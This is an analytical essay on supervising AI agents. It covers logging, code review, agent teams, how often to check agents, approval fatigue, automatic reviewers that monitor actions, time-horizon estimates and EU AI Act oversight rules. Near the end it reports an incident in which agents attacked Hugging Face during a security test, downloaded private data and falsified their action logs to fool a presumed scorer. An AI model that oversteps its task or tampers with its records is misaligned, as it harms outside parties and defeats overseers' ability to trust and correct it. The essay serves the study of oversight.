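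A log of tool calls doesn't include the calculations between them, such as multiplying a salary by 12. To check those, an auditor needs the program and its inputs, including the recorded results of the tool calls, because a database it queried may have changed since. The auditor can then usually rerun the program and inspect any value along the way. This is easier than reconstructing a model's judgment, since a model may reason differently when given the same prompt again.

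Readers can also use logs to check whether the agent did the work. When Patel and colleagues asked models to compare the populations of several countries, some printed the right answer from memory without looking anything up, which a reader couldn't have known from the answer alone.

When an agent processes employee records with a program instead of reading them one at a time, it skips reasoning that a log can't recover. Had the model read each record, it might have detected that four people had changed departments since Tuesday. If the program doesn't compare departments, the changes go undetected during the run, and even a complete log only lets somebody find them later.

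Anthropic counts being able to keep data out of the model's context as a benefit. A scaffold can also replace email addresses or bank details with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real values when the next tool needs them. This protects employees' privacy but conflicts with detailed logging, because a log of every intermediate value would be another copy of the bank details for the company to protect.

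### Reading code before it runs

A program also makes oversight easier because an overseer can read all of it before any of it runs. An overseer who approves calls one at a time has to judge each call without knowing which ones will follow.

Suppose the agent copies the bank details with a program that contains `int(old_account)`, which converts each account number from text to a number and so drops any leading zeros. An overseer who knows Python can find the fault in that one line. If the agent copied the records in 1,200 separate calls, the same fault would appear only in the few accounts that start with a zero, scattered among hundreds of correct ones. The overseer can also test the program on a copy of the database or search it with a simple checker for commands such as "DELETE".

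A comment on Anthropic's proposal, also titled *Code execution with MCP* (2025), suggests reviewing the tools an agent writes before the agent can run them. Agents could then use approved tools freely within set boundaries, so one review would cover many uses. However, a tool that is safe with the data the reviewer had in mind may be unsafe with other data. For example, a conversion tool approved for monthly salaries would give wrong results for employees paid by the week.

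Reading the code helps less when the program's behaviour depends on data it receives while running, such as instructions in a downloaded file or another model's answer about what to do next. No method can predict what every possible program will do, though a scaffold can refuse programs that use such features. Long programs are also hard to review, as the studies of programmers in an earlier section suggest. The comparisons of programs and single calls measured success and cost, not how many faults a reviewer found, so the case for auditing code is based on reasoning rather than a direct test.

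Designers can use different step sizes for different parts of a job. In its guide to a similar feature, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model which stage of the work to do in a program and which tools the program may use there. A general instruction to use programs efficiently doesn't specify which work belongs in a program. Developers can also restrict which tools a program is able to call. In the payroll job, programs could read and convert the records, while deleting the old table would require a separate call that a person can approve.

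*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a program should handle the intermediate results that the model doesn't need to think about. To find the distance between two addresses, for example, a program can look up the coordinates and calculate the answer without showing the coordinates to the model. A result should go back to the model if it might change the plan, reveal an unfamiliar data format, show that the current approach is wrong, or require the model to interpret its meaning. This rule is meant to improve performance, but it also suits an overseer, because the agent makes its decisions at these points.

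On a test with real outside services, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 15.7% with its normal tool calls, 25.5% with CodeAct, and 35.3% after Du and colleagues trained it on examples that followed their rule. Some of that last gain may come from the training rather than the size of the actions. The rule is also hard to apply when results are unexpected, because an agent must decide what to keep inside a program before seeing them. A program can include tests and return early when one fails, for example if the number of converted records isn't 1,200.

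### One agent or a team

An agent can also hand a subtask to another agent. Du and colleagues note that this keeps the main context short but makes the work less transparent and makes it harder to step in or recover partway.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and instructions and matched limits on computation. In one kind of team, a coordinator divided the work, checked the results and combined them. In another, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Two other kinds let the agents talk to each other, one with a coordinator and one without.

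| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the planning tasks, each move depended on the last. To craft a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could have seen both, and the team used up its budget on messages. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning, and independent agents did worst, at 17.0%.

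A coordinator helped contain some errors. Agents ignored a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, in 24.1% when they worked independently, and in 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions also became less common with a coordinator. But the coordinated team needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%, so on average, checking by a coordinator brought a team's failure rate back to about that of a single agent.

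Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these results that a team helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurts if it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, though each combination had only 20 tasks. The statistical effect behind the threshold also becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks.

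*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another model playing the customer. Each team had one agent that planned and talked to the customer, one that made all the changes to the database, and one that advised on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the paper's technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations, the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, so under the rule, a team should have helped, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

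Many of the failures happened because the team of agents ran out of budget, even though it could write four times as much as the single agent wrote in most conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it wrote 5.5 times as much. The main safety reason for dividing the work this way was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but the team did not measurably reduce them.

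The team had a serious design flaw in that its planner couldn't see descriptions of the tools named in its orders. As a result, only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Some named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders. Correcting the flaw raised the share that went through as written to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the correction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

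### Fixed pipelines and free agents

A designer can also decide the order of the steps in advance. In a fixed pipeline, a program calls the model at set stages, whereas a free agent chooses each action itself. Researchers have compared the two mostly on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software. A fix counts if the project's tests pass.

SWE-agent, a free coding agent from 2024, gave the model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. According to Yang and colleagues, these commands raised its success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain command line. Agentless, also from 2024, took every bug through the same stages of finding the faulty code, writing several possible repairs and testing them, so the model never chose what to do next. Its developers reported that it fixed 32% of a 300-bug version of SWE-bench for about 70 cents a bug, a better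 result than those of the open-source agents they compared it with.

The free agents have since improved a lot with much simpler scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line, yet it fixes more than 74% of the bugs in a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Most of that progress probably comes from better models, since the scaffold provides so little. The figures for the three systems come from different models and different sets of bugs, so they can't show what a pipeline would add today.

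Yang and colleagues' experiment is more informative about the tools, because it kept the model and the rest of the agent the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 fixed about as many bugs with a command line as with their special editing tools, whereas such tools had added 10.7 points in 2024.

Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that imposed steps lower agents' performance. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, the newest models benefited from larger actions more reliably than the older ones. Yang and Shi's imposed cycle of planning and consulting lowered the success of the agent team they tested, though the design flaw makes that result hard to generalise. But three of the four agents in *ChainWorld*, described in the previous section, completed more work when given their tasks one at a time. None of these experiments compared a fixed pipeline with an agent free to choose its own steps, using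 the same current model for both.

A pipeline makes oversight easier because its stages end at points known in advance. An overseer of Agentless can check the list of suspect files before the model writes any repairs. An agent that chooses its own steps may search, edit, test and search again without producing such a list. A developer could restore that checkpoint by asking the agent to stop and report which files it suspects, without dictating the order of its other steps.

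If a model fixes about as many bugs with one set of tools as with another, a developer can choose the set that leaves the clearest record for an overseer. In the tests with Claude Code and Codex, that choice would have changed the cost of the work much more than the number of tasks completed.

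## How often to stop an agent for a check

A clear record helps only if somebody reads it, and reading it takes the overseer's time. Engineers who run long computations face a similar tradeoff. Saving a computation's state slows it down, but a fault destroys all work since the last save. In 1974 John Young published a formula for how often to save, and the same reasoning gives a first estimate of how often to check an agent.

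### A rule for the interval

Suppose an agent works for $t$ minutes between checks, each check costs $C$ minutes, and errors arrive at random at a rate of $r$ per minute. The overseer finds every error at the next check, and the agent redoes the work that came after it. An error is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so it spoils $t/2$ minutes of work on average. For each minute of work, the cost of checks and errors together is

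$$\frac{C}{t}+\frac{rt}{2}.$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $-C/t^2+r/2$, equals zero, which gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{r}}.$$

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes one error per 1,000 minutes, the best interval between checks is $\sqrt{2\times5\times1{,}000}$, or 100 minutes. If it makes a quarter as many errors, the best interval is 200 minutes, so it still needs half as many checks.

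The table shows what other intervals would cost at one error per 1,000 minutes, as a share of the time spent working.

| Minutes between checks | Checking | Redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 480 | 1% | 24% | 25% |

Nobody knows an agent's error rate exactly, but the rule works well even with a rough estimate. An overseer who misjudges the rate by a factor of four picks an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which raises the overhead from 10% to 12.5%.

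Only the fixed part of the time a check takes affects the best interval. If an overseer needs 5 minutes to recall where the job stands, plus one minute to read every ten minutes of work, the reading adds 10% to the work time whatever the interval, and 100 minutes is still best. If the overseer can't tell when an error happened, the best interval falls to 71 minutes, because the agent has to redo everything since the last check. The best interval rises to 316 minutes if a minute of the agent's work is worth only a tenth as much as a minute of the overseer's time. Cheap agents therefore give companies a financial reason to check less often, even when the agents are no more reliable.

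### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that every check finds every error. If each check instead finds a given error with probability $d$, independently of earlier checks, the average delay before discovery grows from $t/2$ to $t(1/d-1/2)$. At $d=0.5$, the best interval in the example falls from 100 minutes to 58. But an overseer who doesn't understand a kind of error will miss it every time, and then checking more often only adds work.

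Errors can also spread. If the payroll agent converts one salary wrongly, it can redo that salary, but if it then calculates taxes and pension contributions from the wrong figure, it has more to repair with every step. Suppose the repair time grows with the square of the delay, so that an error found after 20 minutes takes 20 minutes to repair and one found after 100 minutes takes 500. The best interval between checks is then 53 minutes. An error may also spread all at once, for example when the payroll program starts to read from the new database.

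The rule fails completely for damage that the agent can't undo. Suppose such damage occurs at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute and costs $D$ each time. The total becomes

$$\frac{C}{t}+\frac{rt}{2}+\lambda D,$$

and the new term doesn't contain $t$. The formula therefore recommends the same interval for an agent that can delete the only copy of the bank details as for one that can't.

A check before the action can reduce this cost. It is worth making when

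$$p\,d\,D>C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong and $d$ is the chance that the check finds out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new payroll table is faulty when the agent is about to delete the old one, a check would find the fault 80% of the time, and rebuilding the data would take 50 hours. The check saves 24 minutes on average and costs 5. It is worth making even if the last routine check was a minute ago.

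The other two failures strengthen the case for this check. While the old table exists, the overseer can still find a missed error at the next check, and the agent can repair it from the original. Deleting the table makes every undiscovered error permanent. The deletion command may look correct even if the work it depends on is wrong, so the overseer has to examine both. The overseer has to do the same just before an error could spread to another system. If the deletion is part of a longer program, the check has to come before the program starts, or the program has to pause for it just before the deletion.

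Sometimes a designer can make the action reversible instead. The agent could rename the old table and delete it a month later, or hold outgoing emails for an hour. The ordinary interval rule then applies until the delay runs out.

Checking every irreversible action might not take much time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an overseer would review one action in 125. The figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the data for privacy reasons. The rate may also be higher in other fields, since almost half of the sample was software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version.

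### How people supervise agents now

Few people check agents at fixed intervals. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

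By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each command or file change. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

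That is plausible, but Anthropic counted interruptions, so its data don't show how many faults users missed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more help.

On Anthropic's wider platform, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

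An agent can also ask to be checked. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of the time it stopped to request approval. These stops place checks where the agent is unsure, which a timer can't do. They don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or one that tries to avoid being checked.

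### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The acceptance rate alone can't show whether that has happened. Let $q$ be the share of requests that a careful reviewer would refuse, $d$ the share of those that users do refuse, and $f$ the share of good requests that they refuse anyway. Then

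$$qd+(1-q)f=0.07.$$

This equation fits a vigilant user who receives 7% bad requests and refuses exactly those. It also fits a user who refuses 7% of requests at random without reading them, whose checks are worthless. A company could find out which is closer to the truth by planting requests that it knows to be bad and counting how many of them users refuse.

About 93 prompts in 100 leave the agent's action unchanged, which limits how often a check can help. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read, a user spends about 143 seconds reading for each refusal. If one refusal in ten prevents real harm, the user reads for about 24 minutes per harm prevented. That is little time to spend saving a database but a lot to spend preventing a badly named file.

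The interval rule also suggests that requiring approval for every action stops ordinary work too often. Suppose each action takes 30 seconds, every refusal catches an error, and every error can be undone. A ten-second check is then worth making after about every third action. If many refusals are changes of mind rather than caught errors, the best interval is longer.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. A second model reviews every other action before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action and judges a script by what the script would do, which prevents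 the agent from hiding a deletion inside a larger step. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

In Anthropic's tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the system would stop about 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones.

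In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model classified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is much better than having no checks but doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

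Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports similar results for its automatic reviewer. The reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue by itself. Only about 7% of conversations lead to an interruption for the user. These figures don't include how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so the low interruption rate could mean that it detects danger accurately or that it allows too much.

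Under the interval rule, the best interval between checks gets shorter as each check gets faster, so automatic reviewers can check often. A program that takes a second or two can examine every risky action, so a person can spend their time on the few where a mistake would be permanent.

### How long agents can work

The other quantity in the rule is the error rate, and the best-known evidence on it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent would complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person.

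Time horizons have grown quickly. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR then added longer tasks and published new results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, reach about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take humans are estimates.

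Agents do much worse on the work people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

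If failures arrived at a constant rate, each of these results would imply a best interval between checks. For a horizon of $H$ minutes, the failure rate would be $r=\ln 2/H$. The table assumes that each check takes 5 minutes and measures work by the time a person would need to do it.

| Evidence | Work per failure | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR, horizon of 5 hours | 7 hours | 66 minutes |
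| METR, horizon of 40 hours | 58 hours | 186 minutes |
| OpenAI, 46% success at 3 hours | 4 hours | 48 minutes |

An overseer who used METR's latest horizon to schedule checks on work like OpenAI's would wait almost four times too long between them and roughly double the combined cost of checks and errors. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish work that takes a person 48 minutes in under ten minutes. The table also shows that the best interval between checks grows more slowly than the horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the interval doubles about every seven months.

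METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, whereas real work depends on context that nobody has written down. In METR's newer tests of judgment, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work at 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they rely on one commentator's extrapolations, but OpenAI's own success rates also suggest a gap.

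The assumption that agents fail at a constant rate is also doubtful. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that many failures depend on the task rather than happening at random moments. If an agent is bound to fail at a task, the best time for a check is near the start, when the overseer can change the plan without losing much work.

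The horizons also depend on statistical choices. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

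A single average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models. If the tasks were equally long, the coding work would need checks about 2.4 times as often.

Agents still complete long tasks with the help of human checks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI found that over 70% of people who used Codex in May 2026 gave it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour.

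### Checking after the fact

When nobody stops an agent in time, an overseer can still read the record afterwards. The largest public example is the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

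The stored reasoning helped investigators establish why the agents downloaded private data. A log of actions would have shown the downloads, which could have been an attempt to steal the test's answers. The reasoning showed that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so investigators couldn't have guessed this motive from the test's set-up.

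In their reasoning, at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, although the behavior looks like an attempt to hide from human overseers. The agents had also written that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so the investigators could rule out a simple misunderstanding of the rules.

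Action logs were unreliable on their own. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents stated in their reasoning what they were trying to do, so subtler falsification might have escaped notice. An overseer who wants to rely on logs therefore has to collect them somewhere the agent can't reach.

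The stored reasoning may leave out what drove a decision. The record also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

The biggest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so during their six days on site the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Still, the investigators judged that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without the agents.

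A check that takes this much work can only be done rarely. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log all incidents in which agents clearly go against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the most serious ones. Such investigations might help developers prevent the next attack, but they can't limit the damage from the attack being investigated.

### What the law requires

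Lawmakers could prescribe how often people must check an agent. Anthropic opposes requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules about whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from light rules, but for actions that people can undo, the interval rule supports its argument. The argument is much weaker for the 0.8% of actions that people can't undo.

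The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no general step size. Its main rules on logging and oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It doesn't specify how much work one entry may cover, so a developer might log every tool call or only the larger stages of a job. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

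Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which is a problem close to approval fatigue. The article sets no interval between checks and doesn't generally require approval of each action.

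The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, and nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For this one kind of decision, the Act requires a check before the action, however recently anyone last checked the system.
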